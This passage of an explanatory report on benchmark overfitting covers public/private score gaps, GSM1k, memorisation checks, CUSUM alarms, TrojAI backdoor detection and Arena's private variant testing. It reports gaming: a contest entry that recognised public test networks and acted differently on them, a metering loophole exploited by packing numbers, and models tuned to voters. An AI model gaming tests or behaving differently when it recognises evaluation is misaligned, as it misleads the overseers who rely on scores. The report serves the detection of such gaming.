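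Real tests have similar limits. Xiao and Cheng use a two-sided test, which needs an effect of 2.8 standard errors for the same power. They calculate that the smallest effects they could reliably detect on their four benchmarks were between 3.4 and 5.0 points.

Finding no gap between public and private scores rules out only a large gap. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several mental skills, estimated the ability of 47 model configurations separately on public and private items. The two estimates correlated at 0.97, and no model stood out as much better on the public items. That makes severe inflation of any one model's public score unlikely. But the models ranged widely in ability, so the correlation could be this high even if a few had small gaps.

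### GSM1k, a private twin of GSM8K

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested whether popular language models had overfitted to GSM8K, whose questions had been public since 2021. The test used GSM1k, a private counterpart that Scale AI paid people to write, at a total cost of about $180,000.

To match the two benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues showed each writer three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve, and had them write a new one with that number of steps, without help from a language model. Other people then solved the new problems without seeing the answers, and the researchers discarded any problem where the solver's answer differed from the writer's. This and a further quality check reduced 2,108 problems to 1,375. The new problems had slightly larger answers than GSM8K's, so the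 researchers removed more problems until the answers were similar in size. The first version of the paper used 1,250 problems and the final version 1,205.

People could barely tell GSM1k problems from GSM8K problems. When 19 crowdworkers tried to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five, they succeeded 21.8 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. In another test, 14 people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 GSM8K problems. This suggests that GSM1k is no harder than GSM8K, though tests with so few people could have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

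A third check is even weaker. Zhang and colleagues ran two older models whose training data predates GSM8K and found almost no gap between their GSM8K and GSM1k scores. But those models solved only about 2 and 6 percent of the problems, so the gap would have been near zero even if GSM1k were considerably harder.

The first version of the paper reported drops of up to 13 percentage points from GSM8K to GSM1k. In the final version, the largest drop was 8 points, for Yi-6B-Chat, which fell from 43.7 to 35.7 percent. Between the two versions, the researchers removed 45 problems and raised the maximum answer length from 256 to 1,000 tokens so that fewer solutions were cut off.

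The smaller drops are still too large for chance to explain easily. The five largest were between 6.3 and 8.0 points, with z-scores from 3.2 to 4.5, so all five would exceed even the Bonferroni threshold for 40 developers. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k in almost every size and release, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern less strongly. The leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had little or no drop.

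Mistral Large, the company's strongest model, also had no gap, although its smaller models did. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral kept the test questions out of the training data for only one model. They think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve this kind of problem whether or not it has seen the test. High scores also leave less room for inflation, since a model that can already solve 95 percent of the problems can gain at most five points.

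To look for memorisation, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the exact text of the GSM8K test questions. Models that assigned a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (p = 0.03). This is consistent with some models having memorised part of the test, but the relationship is loose. Math-Shepherd, one of the most overfitted models, assigned the questions a relatively low probability. The Llemma models, whose developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data, assigned them a high probability but had almost no gap.

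Zhang and colleagues conclude that contamination is probably not the whole explanation. Developers may also have trained on similar problems, or chosen the version of a model that scored best on GSM8K. Choosing a version this way is adaptive overfitting, which can't be detected by measuring how familiar the model is with the text of the questions.

### Newer comparisons

Coding benchmarks now have similar counterparts. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, for example by requiring lowercase filenames. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) ran two recent models on both versions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8 percent on the original tasks and 62.5 percent on the changed ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro scored 83.8 and 68.0 percent.

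The paper attributes DeepSeek's 13.3-point drop and Kimi's 15.8-point drop to overfitting. That may be right, but the modified tasks could also be harder, and the comparison had no reference model known to be free of overfitting. The two drops differ by only 2.5 points, and either explanation could produce similar drops in both models.

*MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of how well models use external software tools, has 500 public and 500 private tasks. Most models do better on the public half. The gap averages 8.4 points for OpenAI's models, 5.2 for Google's, 4.8 for Anthropic's and 3.8 for open-source models. The largest gap is 9.6 points, at least three times the standard error, which is at most 3.2 points with 500 tasks in each half. But if the open-source average is the normal gap, this one is only 5.8 points larger than normal. For a model that completes about half the tasks, that gives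 a z of 1.8, which is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

The clustering of gaps by developer is more suggestive than any single gap. However, models from one company often share training data and make similar mistakes, so their gaps are not independent confirmations. The benchmark's maintainers treat the pattern as a reason to keep watching, not as evidence of contamination.

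### What else produces a gap

A significant gap shows that the two scores differ by more than chance would explain. The maintainer still has to rule out several other causes before attributing the gap to adaptive overfitting.

| Cause | Which models show a gap | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Harder private items | Nearly all | Subtract the gap of reference models of similar ability |
| Different topics or formats | Those weaker on what the private set emphasises | Compare scores within each topic and format |
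| Errors in the private answer key | Nearly all, especially the strongest | Have experts review items that strong models miss |
| Rigid automatic marking | Those that phrase answers unusually | Have people mark a sample |
| Contamination with public items | Those trained on the items, even on a first submission | Use paraphrases, or look for reproduced test items |
| Adaptive overfitting | Those whose developers used earlier public scores | Compare early and late submissions |

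A difference in topics can produce the whole six-point gap in the opening example. Suppose the model gets 90 percent of algebra questions and 70 percent of geometry questions right on both sets. If algebra makes up 60 percent of the public set and 30 percent of the private set, with geometry making up the rest, the overall scores are 82 and 76 percent. Subtracting an average reference gap may not correct for this, because a reference model that is equally good at both subjects has no gap. Comparing public and private scores separately for each subject removes the effect of the topic mix.

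Answer formats can matter even more than topics. Dekoninck and colleagues found an excess gap of 39 points for the small model Phi-2 when they compared GSM8K with MathQA, another mathematics benchmark. They attribute this to answer format rather than memorisation, because GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, as Phi-2 was trained to do, while MathQA requires it to pick an option immediately.

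Dekoninck and colleagues argue that reference models correct for errors in the answer key that affect every model. The correction works best when the reference models are about as strong as the model being tested, because errors take more points from stronger models. If 5 percent of the private answers are wrong, a model that would otherwise score 95 percent loses almost five points, but one that would score 40 percent loses only two. Weak reference models would make a leading model look overfitted when it isn't.

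Marking problems can create or hide a gap. Automatic marking gave Claude 3 Opus 80.2 percent on GSM8K and 82.5 on GSM1k, a gap of −2.3 points. When people marked the answers instead, the scores rose to 95.5 and 95.2 percent, a gap of 0.3 points. The prompt had a larger effect on DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL. With the standard prompt, it scored about 20 percent on both benchmarks and did slightly better on GSM1k. With another prompt, it scored 75.4 percent on GSM8K and 64.6 on GSM1k. That gap of 10.8 points exceeds the maximum of 8 that Zhang and colleagues report for their standard prompt.

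Contamination is the hardest alternative explanation to separate from adaptive overfitting, because both raise only the public score. Paraphrasing the public items helps to tell them apart. A model that has memorised the wording does worse on the paraphrases, while one chosen because it happens to know the particular facts in the public set should keep much of its advantage. Both should do worse on entirely new questions.

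The paraphrase check fails if the developer trained on paraphrases. Xiao and Cheng analysed models deliberately trained that way. After correction, the models scored 9 points lower on the original questions than on the paraphrases, so the check flagged none of them. Their scores on the paraphrases and on newly written questions differed by 33 points, which exposed the problem.

More direct evidence comes from letting a model keep writing after it has answered a question. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* did this with four base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, and counted another test item as leaked only if the model then wrote it out in full, with its official answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80 percent of the GSM8K test set and 96 percent of HumanEval, a set of programming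 problems, including a misspelling in one of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 0.8 percent of GSM8K and 9 percent of HumanEval.

A model that recites test questions word for word is close to proof of contamination, because selecting versions by score cannot teach a model to do this. Failure to recite them is much weaker evidence, since a model may have learned from test items without being able to repeat them. The amount of recited text also doesn't measure how much the score is inflated. Counting every leaked item as wrong lowered ERNIE's GSM8K score from 91 to 17 percent, but the model could probably have solved many of those problems without having seen them.

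Adaptive overfitting can occur without any of these signs. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* describes a contest in which competitors discussed a default rule for one type of puzzle that raised the public score and lowered the private one. Using such a rule involves no memorisation, so paraphrasing the puzzles would not expose it. A developer has to see scores before fitting a model to them, so a gap that grows as the same developer keeps submitting points to adaptive overfitting. If the gap is present at the first submission, it points to contamination or a difference between the sets.

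## Tracking scores across successive submissions

A single comparison of scores cannot show whether a developer's public-private gap is widening, so the maintainer needs records that start with the developer's first submission.

### What to log

| Entry | Use |
|---|---|
| Developer, including linked accounts | Adds up everything one developer could have learned from the scores |
| Date | Puts results in order and links them to other events, such as a leak |
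| Model version, with a stored copy if possible | Lets the maintainer re-run an old version later |
| Test procedure version (prompt, scoring code, time limits) | Separates a change in the test from a change in the model |
| Public and private scores | Give the gap |
| Result on every item | Allows paired comparisons and exposes near-identical entries |
| Running count of submissions | Shows how many scores the developer has already seen |

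The number of submissions and their dates provide different information. A developer who submits ten versions in a week has had ten chances to learn from the scores, even though little time has passed.

Item-level results help identify related submissions when the developer's name is unreliable. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* warns that competitors can lightly alter a shared high-scoring model and enter it many times as seemingly independent work. Such entries would still get nearly the same items right and wrong.

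Some contests already keep part of this log in public. In *Feedback & Suggestions*, a discussion thread on the machine-learning contest platform AIcrowd, the organisers of a 2026 contest point participants to a page that gives the exact version of the scoring software for each submission. But *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's survey of the methods in that contest, notes that AIcrowd does not publish a hash of the files it grades, so participants cannot prove that the copy they kept is the one that was scored.

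### Four patterns in the scores

| Pattern | Innocent reading | Suspicious reading |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores rise | The model is getting better | The developer is tuning to the benchmark's style, or private items have leaked |
| Public rises, private stays flat | Chance, or progress on a topic that the private set hardly covers | The developer is fitting the public items |
| Public rises, private falls | Chance, or a trade-off between topics | The developer is keeping changes that suit the public items and harm the model elsewhere |
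| Both jump suddenly | The developer has switched to a stronger base model, or the scoring has changed | Private items have leaked, or the developer has found a flaw in the scoring |

*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) plots public and private scores over the course of past Kaggle competitions and finds that they generally move together, though both vary considerably. In one exception, public error fell steadily until it was almost zero, while private error fell only gradually. A contest's design can contribute to such a gap. In a contest on forecasting Walmart's sales, the public and private scores covered different periods, so a method could suit one better than the other.

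A private score can stay flat even when the developer acts in good faith. *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) examines one entry to a contest on analysing ultrasound images. The large design decisions held up on the private data, but the small corrections that the entrant kept because they raised the public score did not. A typical correction improved the public score by 0.003, with a standard error of perhaps 0.005 to 0.008. Such a change has only about a 60 to 70 percent chance of helping at all. The entrant had built a safeguard against this from the same public data, and it did not work.

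When a test has few items, public and private scores can differ by chance alone. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) reports that an entry in which the model repeatedly reviewed and rewrote its answers scored 18.18 points lower on the private test than on the public one, and attributes the drop to overfitting. Several entries had the same public score, 72.73. These numbers fit a public test of only 11 tasks, since 8/11 is 72.73 percent and 2/11 is 18.18 percent. The standard error of the public score alone would then be about 13 points, so the drop is weak evidence of overfitting.

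A sudden jump in both the public and private scores can come from a loophole in the scoring, and there may then be no gap between them. In the 2026 AIcrowd contest, the score depends partly on how much computation a program uses. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 update* (2026), the metering software at first counted an operation on 64-bit numbers the same as one on 32-bit numbers. Many participants packed two 32-bit numbers into one 64-bit number so that two operations counted as one. The trick works on any test item, public or private, so comparing the two scores would not expose it.

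### Comparing two versions item by item

When a developer submits a new version, the items on which both versions were right or both were wrong cancel out. The comparison depends only on b, the number of items that the new version gets right and the old one got wrong, and c, the number that it gets wrong and the old one got right. On n items,

change in score = (b − c) / n, with SE ≈ √(b + c) / n.

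Suppose a new version on the hypothetical leaderboard correctly answers 70 of the 1,000 public items that the previous version missed, and misses 40 that the previous version got right. Its public score rises by 3.0 points, with a standard error of 1.05. On the 400 private items it gains 20 and loses 20, so the change in its private score is zero, with a standard error of 1.58. The gap between the two scores has widened by 3.0 points, with a standard error of √(1.05² + 1.58²), or 1.9 points. The resulting z is about 1.6, just short of the 1.645 required for a one-sided 5 percent test. If the maintainer had kept only the overall scores and treated them as independent, the standard error would have been about 3.3 points and the same change would have looked like noise.

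The public gain on its own has a z of 2.9, but selection by public score may have inflated it.

Comparing each version only with the one before can miss slow inflation. A gap that widens by half a point a month is too small to notice in any single comparison but reaches six points in a year. The maintainer should also compare the latest version with the first.

### A cumulative-sum alarm

Running a new test of the gap every month makes false alarms more likely. Twelve independent tests at the 5 percent level have a 46 percent chance of producing at least one, and testing more often raises that chance. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated the monitoring of an AI product whose answers are scored by a language model. An ordinary z-test, repeated on recent data after every new observation, raised a false alarm in 75 percent of the runs in which nothing had changed.

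A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, combines the evidence from successive months into one running total. Page proposed it in 1954, and people use it to monitor quality control and, more recently, machine-learning systems, according to *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025). For a developer's excess gap, the rule is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + gₜ − k).

Here gₜ is the excess gap in month t divided by its standard error, k is an allowance that the maintainer subtracts every month, and S starts at zero. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold h. S cannot fall below zero, so a long run of small gaps does not offset later inflation.

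With k = 0.5 and h = 3.5, five months might look like this:

| Month | Excess gap, in standard errors | Running total S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 4.0 (alarm) |

No single month reaches 1.645, but four consecutive months bring the total over the threshold. The hypothetical leaderboard has an item-by-item standard error of 1.77 points, so an excess gap of 1.5 standard errors is about 2.7 points.

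According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, the best k is half the shift that the maintainer wants to detect, so the common choice of 0.5 suits a shift of one standard error. The threshold then sets the balance between false alarms and delay. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) gives an approximation by Siegmund for the average number of checks before an alarm:

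(e^(−2θH) + 2θH − 1) / (2θ²), where H = h + 1.166.

In this formula, θ is the true excess gap, in standard errors, minus k. For an honest developer, θ is −0.5 and the alarm sounds after about 200 checks on average. For a developer with a steady excess gap of 1.5 standard errors, θ is 1 and the average is about four checks.

For a single developer, 200 monthly checks take nearly 17 years. A maintainer who watches 40 developers makes 200 checks in five months and should expect two or three false alarms a year. Raising h to 5 reduces this to about one every two years, but increases the average delay in detecting the developer with inflated scores from four months to nearly six. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives 465 checks between false alarms for k = 0.5 and h = 5. This agrees with the formula, because that chart detects shifts in both directions and so has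 twice as many false alarms.

Li found that the Page–Hinkley test, a close relative of this method, raised false alarms in only 8 percent of runs after careful calibration, but also detected a real, subtle change in the scoring model only 8 percent of the time. Li's alternative treats monitoring as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The program starts with one unit of imaginary money and fixes each bet before the next result arrives. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, and the money has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units, however often someone checks. On the same data, this method detected the subtle change in 97 percent of runs and raised false alarms in 3 percent.

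### When the same private items return every month

The figure of 200 checks assumes that chance errors in different months are independent, which they are not if the maintainer reuses the same items. Suppose the random division happened to give the public set many items that suit a developer's models. The developer's January and February models would then both show a gap, because they mostly get the same items right, and the alarm would count the same chance error each month. The four gaps of 1.5 in the example could have arisen this way.

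If an honest developer submitted the same model every month, the model's excess gap would never change, and any gap above 0.79 standard errors would trigger the alarm within a year. A gap that large occurs by chance 21 percent of the time, so among 40 such developers the maintainer should expect eight or nine false alarms in the first year. Li's guarantee would also fail, because each month's result would help to predict the next and the bets would no longer be fair.

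New private items each month would remove most of the shared luck, though not the part that comes from the public items, and they are expensive. A cheaper remedy is to base the alarm on the monthly change in the gap, taken from the paired comparison, instead of on the gap itself. This cancels the shared luck, but it also cancels any inflation already present at the first submission, so the alarm detects only a widening gap.

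A maintainer who divided one pool at random can also find the right threshold by simulation. The simulation takes a developer's stored results for the year, randomly reassigns which 1,000 of the 1,400 items count as public, and recalculates the running total for every month. Each reassignment is unrelated to the developer's behavior, so any alarm it produces is false. After several thousand repetitions, the maintainer sets the threshold at a level that only 5 percent of them exceed. Near-duplicate items must be reassigned together, as they were in the original division.

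### Has the model changed, or the test?

A participant in the AIcrowd contest submitted the same code on two consecutive days. The measured computation and running times were the same, but the penalty was much larger on the second day. The organisers explained that they had updated the software that divides running time into categories. The update affected every score, so they re-evaluated all the submissions.

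The unchanged code had accidentally served as a reference model. A maintainer can do this deliberately by storing a few frozen models and running them on both sets every month. If a developer's private score falls by three points and the reference models' scores fall by about as much, the test procedure has probably changed. If the reference scores hold steady, the change is in the developer's model. This check is sensitive because a frozen model answers the same items each time, so luck in the choice of items cancels out and only the randomness in its answers remains.

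Some changes in procedure affect only certain models. Raising the limit on answer length, for example, helps a model that reasons at length but not one that answers in a word. The reference models should therefore resemble the submitted ones, and the maintainer should also re-run the developer's previous version under the new procedure. The reference models also need to run on the maintainer's own machines, since a company can change a model behind an API without telling anyone.

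If a language model marks the answers, the maintainer can check it separately with stored answers. Li had a scoring model regularly re-mark 200 fixed answers that people had already rated. A change in the monitored product cannot affect those marks, so any shift must come from the scoring model. When Li replaced the scoring model with a newer version, the monitor detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another. The number of stored answers matters. With 50 stored answers, less frequent checks and an artificially harsher scoring model, the monitor wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs.

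### TrojAI's train, test and holdout scores

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the TrojAI programme, plots real score trajectories on three sets. The teams wrote detectors to judge whether an AI model contains a hidden backdoor, so each test item was itself an AI model. The February 2021 round had 1,007 models in a published training set, 288 in a test set and 288 in a holdout set. The leaderboard showed test scores but not holdout scores.

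Besides comparing test and holdout scores, the evaluators could use the training set to check for memorisation. A detector that had memorised the published models would do much better on them than on the two hidden sets.

The first submission from the Perspecta-PurdueRutgers team did poorly. The next three did very well on the training set but poorly on the test and holdout sets, which suggests that they had overfitted to the published models. In the fifth, the training result got worse but the test and holdout results improved, and the team reached the round's target. The last submission from TrinitySRITrojAI followed the same pattern. A maintainer who watched only the training scores would have mistaken both improvements for setbacks.

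In the three teams' graphs, the test results do not rise clearly above the holdout results, but a small advantage could have gone unnoticed. For a detector that judges 90 percent of models correctly, the difference in accuracy between two sets of 288 models has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points.

Reese and colleagues also tested detectors from three rounds on data from the other rounds. This can reveal tuning to one round's distribution, which a holdout set from the same round would not reveal. TrinitySRITrojAI's detectors from the February 2021 round did well on that round's models but poorly on those from the two earlier rounds. Some of Perspecta-PurdueRutgers' detectors did well on one earlier round and reasonably on the other, although the team could also have trained on the published data from those rounds.

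### Public, private and fresh networks on AIcrowd

AIcrowd runs its 2026 contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, with the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation unrelated to ARC Prize. According to AIcrowd's contest page, a program receives the weights of a randomly generated neural network and has to estimate the average output of each neuron within a fixed computing budget. The organisers explain in *Phase 1 final evaluation question* how they test for overfitting. They ran every first-phase submission on 50 public and 50 private networks to monitor how closely the two results tracked each other. After the phase closed, each team could nominate up to two submissions for a test on newly generated networks, and only that test decided the prizes.

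The organisers reported that some submissions clearly overfit to the public networks and even used the networks' names and ID numbers. The rules allowed this because it would not help on the fresh private networks. From item-level records, one participant noticed a submission that used exactly the same amount of computation on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones. It had probably recognised the public networks, since an honest program would not need to treat the two groups differently.

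The same records may have exposed more than the maintainers intended. The private scores stay hidden until the second phase closes, according to the participant skye_nygaard (2026), but another participant found running times for all 100 networks in the code of the submission pages. These times probably reveal little about the right answers, but on a benchmark with written questions they could show which items are long or difficult.

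Fifty networks per set is also a small number for monitoring. skye_nygaard's entry scored 14 times worse on its worst public network than on its best, so a few unusual networks can create a gap between the sets' scores. The final test avoids this problem because the organisers can generate as many networks as they need to separate close competitors, using only computing time. Few benchmarks have that option, because people have to write their questions.

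AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) announced that the daily limit for the second phase would drop from 50 submissions per team to 10. A team could still make 300 submissions in a month.

### From a flag to a sanction

After an alarm, the maintainer should first look for a fault in the test. They can check the log to see whether the procedure changed that month and whether the reference models' scores changed too. Experts can review the private items that the developer's newest version got wrong but an earlier version got right.

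If the scores are still flagged, the next step is to run the developer's first and latest versions on reserve items, which have not been used in any earlier score. This shows how much of the improvement carries over to new questions. Suppose the public score has risen by six points since January and the private score by one. With 1,600 reserve items, and two versions that differ on 12 percent of them, the standard error of the improvement is about 0.9 points. A gain of one point on the reserve items would mean that most of the public gain was not real. Any reserve items sent to a company's API then need to be replaced.

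The fresh test measures the inflation but does not explain it, so the maintainer has to ask the developer how it chose its versions and what data it trained on. Some organisers also check the code. AIcrowd's *Final Results & Next Steps* reports that after a power-grid contest with 6,458 submissions, the winners' code had to reproduce predictions consistent with their best leaderboard entries. This check catches entries made by hand or with a different program, but not overfitting through ordinary selection.

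The sanction should depend on what the developer did. A developer who only kept the best-scoring versions has usually broken no rule, and the maintainer can replace the public score with the one from the fresh test. Training on test items or opening extra accounts to get more scores may justify removing the entry or banning the developer. AIcrowd promised to fix any loopholes in the scoring, apply the new rule to every affected submission and re-run them. It said that finding a loophole would not by itself lead to disqualification, but human reviewers could still disqualify a prize contender that had relied mainly on avoiding the computation limit. In the second phase, entries went through automated checks and then a review assisted by AI agents, and a person examined any unresolved cases. The review could continue after an entry had appeared on the leaderboard.

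The final public rescore of the first phase removed two entries whose errors were lower than any published technique could explain. By jamesrahenry's count, 147 other scores stayed within 2 percent of their earlier values, so a general change in the scoring cannot explain the removals. The organisers had not explained publicly how the two entries worked, so other participants could not tell which technique was against the rules.

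## Testing many private variants and publishing the best

A developer's published scores can leave out most of the models it tested. Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena, and now Arena) ranks AI models by people's votes. It lets developers test unreleased models under code names and then decide which ones to release. The public sees scores only for the released models.

### How Arena turns votes into scores

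A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Each of these comparisons is a battle. A simple count of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents, so Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates every model's strength from all the battles together. If model i has strength βᵢ, then

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ)).

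Arena finds the strengths that best fit the votes and converts them to a more readable scale:

Arena score = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × β.

A model with a 10-point lead over another should win about 51 percent of their battles, rising to 57 percent with a 50-point lead and 64 percent with a 100-point lead. Two models' scores can be compared even if the models have never met, as long as shared opponents connect them.

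*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical audit of Arena, calculates that the score of a model facing equally strong opponents has a standard error of about 347/√n points after n votes, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. Arena accounts for this uncertainty when it assigns ranks, so models with overlapping confidence intervals can share a rank.

### Why new prompts do not prevent selection bias

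Visitors keep writing new prompts, so a developer cannot memorise a fixed list of questions. But each variant's score still depends on which prompts, opponents and voters it happened to get, so picking the highest scorer favours lucky variants.

Arena is more exposed than a fixed test set to score inflation from picking the best variant, because each variant is scored on different battles and the random errors in their scores are mostly independent. The best-of-k formula for independent scores therefore applies almost in full. With 27 equally good variants and 3,000 votes each, the best score is about 13 points too high on average.

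New votes after release reduce the inflation, but how fast depends on whether Arena keeps the old ones. If Arena keeps the 3,000 original votes and adds 2,000 new ones, about three fifths of the inflation remains, or 7.6 points. After 27,000 new votes, a tenth remains. If Arena discards the original votes, the inflation disappears at once.

### The 27 variants attributed to Meta

Singh and colleagues combined records of about 2 million battles with leaderboard data on 243 models from 42 developers. Arena removes private variants from the data it releases, so the researchers had to look for them on the site. Between January and March 2025, their program collected 5,864 battles, about 150 a day, and prompted the models to identify themselves. On the main leaderboard, they attributed 27 private variants to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. They found 16 more from Meta on the leaderboard for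 models that interpret images.

The attributions rely on the models' replies about their own identity, which can be wrong. Some of Arena's own systems claimed to be ChatGPT. Seven of Meta's 27 variants, unicorn-engine-1 to unicorn-engine-7, were identified from only one to four replies each. However, most of the other 20 named Meta or its Llama models more than 20 times, and Arena's detailed rebuttal, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, did not dispute the count. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

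Meta did its testing just before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports in its later conference abstract that one developer tested 27 private variants before a public model took second place. The high-scoring Llama 4 entry differed from the model that Meta released for download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was customised to appeal to human voters. Arena published more than 2,000 of the entry's battles and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard. In an interview that Willison also quotes, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later said that the released version had no such tuning and therefore ranked lower.

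More votes for the customised entry would not have corrected this. Arena had to test the model that people could actually use.

### How much does choosing the best variant add?

Singh and colleagues simulated a developer whose variants have an average score of 1200. Testing 20 variants and keeping the best raised the expected score by about 50 points. A summary box in the paper gives an apparently older figure, about 100 points from ten variants, which the main text and appendix do not support.

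Arena objected that the original simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, unrelated to Arena's data. Arena estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said it falls to zero as new votes arrive.

The estimates differ mainly because Arena's figure covers only luck, while the 50 points also include real differences between variants. The following table separates the two, using the best-of-k formula with 3,000 votes per variant. The last two columns assume that the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, which the researchers use as an example.

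| Variants tested | Luck, if all are equally good | Total gain, if they differ | Part of that gain due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 points | 18 points | 2 points |
| 10 | 10 points | 32 points | 3 points |
| 27 | 13 points | 42 points | 4 points |
| 50 | 14 points | 47 points | 4 points |

For 50 equally good variants, the researchers' formula puts the inflation at 17.7 points, which is somewhat high because the formula uses an approximation. They agree with Arena that this inflation eventually disappears as votes accumulate. When the variants differ in quality, they say the bias never disappears, but most of what remains is a real advantage, because the chosen variant wins more battles.

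The factual disagreement is therefore about how much the variants differ, which Arena could settle by publishing their scores. Whether the real part of the gain is fair is a policy question. Singh and colleagues show in another simulation that a developer whose models are weaker on average can outrank a stronger rival by testing several variants while the rival submits only one. Arena argues that testing is beneficial because it helps developers find the version people like most. That defence is reasonable if every developer has the same opportunity, but readers still need to know whether a score comes from one attempt or the best of 27.

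In November 2024, Google's Gemini took first place on the 14th, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o on the 20th, and another version of Gemini on the 21st. Singh and colleagues see these quick changes as a sign that developers were testing several variants in parallel. The evidence for that is circumstantial, but the changes show that a model can gain and lose the lead before many new votes have arrived.

### Two entries for the same model

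The researchers also tested the effect on the real leaderboard. In March 2025 they submitted two copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that they were the same model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them.

Arena replied that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap and that the 17-point gap between their scores is ordinary statistical noise. This is correct, since the published intervals imply a standard error of about 15 points for the difference. But it does not answer the researchers' point, because a developer who can choose to publish only the higher score benefits from that noise. When each score has a standard error of about 11 points, choosing the better of two identical copies adds about six points on average. Because the intervals overlap, the four models that scored between the copies might still have shared a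 rank with both.

In a second test, two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so it probably reflects some real difference in how much voters liked them. But Singh and colleagues describe these as the extremes of the scores, so the typical gap may have been smaller.

### Access to Arena's prompts

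Private testing gives a developer prompts as well as scores. A company that runs its own model receives every prompt when the model is tested through an API. Developers whose models run on someone else's servers could request only 20 percent of the data from their models' battles. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models received 20.4 percent of all prompts sent to models and Google's received 19.2 percent.

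Some of the difference came from how often Arena showed each model. In the researchers' sample, the most frequently shown Google and OpenAI models each appeared in 34 percent of battles on their busiest day, about ten times the highest rate for the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. These maximums are rough. OpenAI's comes from 34 of 100 battles on one day, and the highest of many noisy daily rates tends to be too high. Arena said it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. Both sides agree that exposure was unequal but disagree about whether it was justified.

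Arena also objected to a figure of 8.8 percent for the share of open models and gave its own as 40.9 percent. The gap is mostly due to different definitions of "open". The current paper gives 8.9 percent for fully open-source models and 29.7 percent for models that people can download under more restrictive licences. Together these make 38.6 percent, close to Arena's figure.

A large collection of past prompts is useful because some prompts come up again. Of the single-turn prompts sent to Cohere's models in December 2024, 7.3 percent appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9 percent if close paraphrases are included.

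To estimate the value of this data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a seven-billion-parameter Cohere model, varying only how much of the training data came from Arena battles. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena prompts. For each prompt, GPT-4o chose between the copy's answer and one from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
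|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112 percent in relative terms, while accuracy on MMLU did not improve. This is strong evidence that Arena data can help with distribution tuning. Arena rightly objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and fixed prompts, so the experiment does not show a 112 percent gain on the live leaderboard. The researchers chose ArenaHard because its rankings correlate at 98.6 percent with Arena's, but a correlation across many models does not guarantee that human voters would reward this training as much as GPT-4o did.

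### Was private testing secret or unequal?

Singh and colleagues say that Arena had an unstated policy of letting selected developers test many variants privately. Arena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024. The relevant passage, which Willison (2024) quoted that April, allows anonymous tests of unreleased models but does not specify how many variants a developer may test at once. In its reply, Arena promised to state explicitly that all developers could test several, which suggests that its rules had been unclear on this point.

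It is less clear whether Arena favoured large companies. The researchers found no private models from academic labs and concluded that only some developers knew they could test models privately. Arena said everyone had the same access, limited only by capacity, and large companies tested more because they build more models. It had evaluated nine unreleased Cohere models since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. The researchers' scraping found only six from Cohere, including some they had submitted for their own experiments, so it probably missed variants from other developers too.

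### What Arena changed by late 2026

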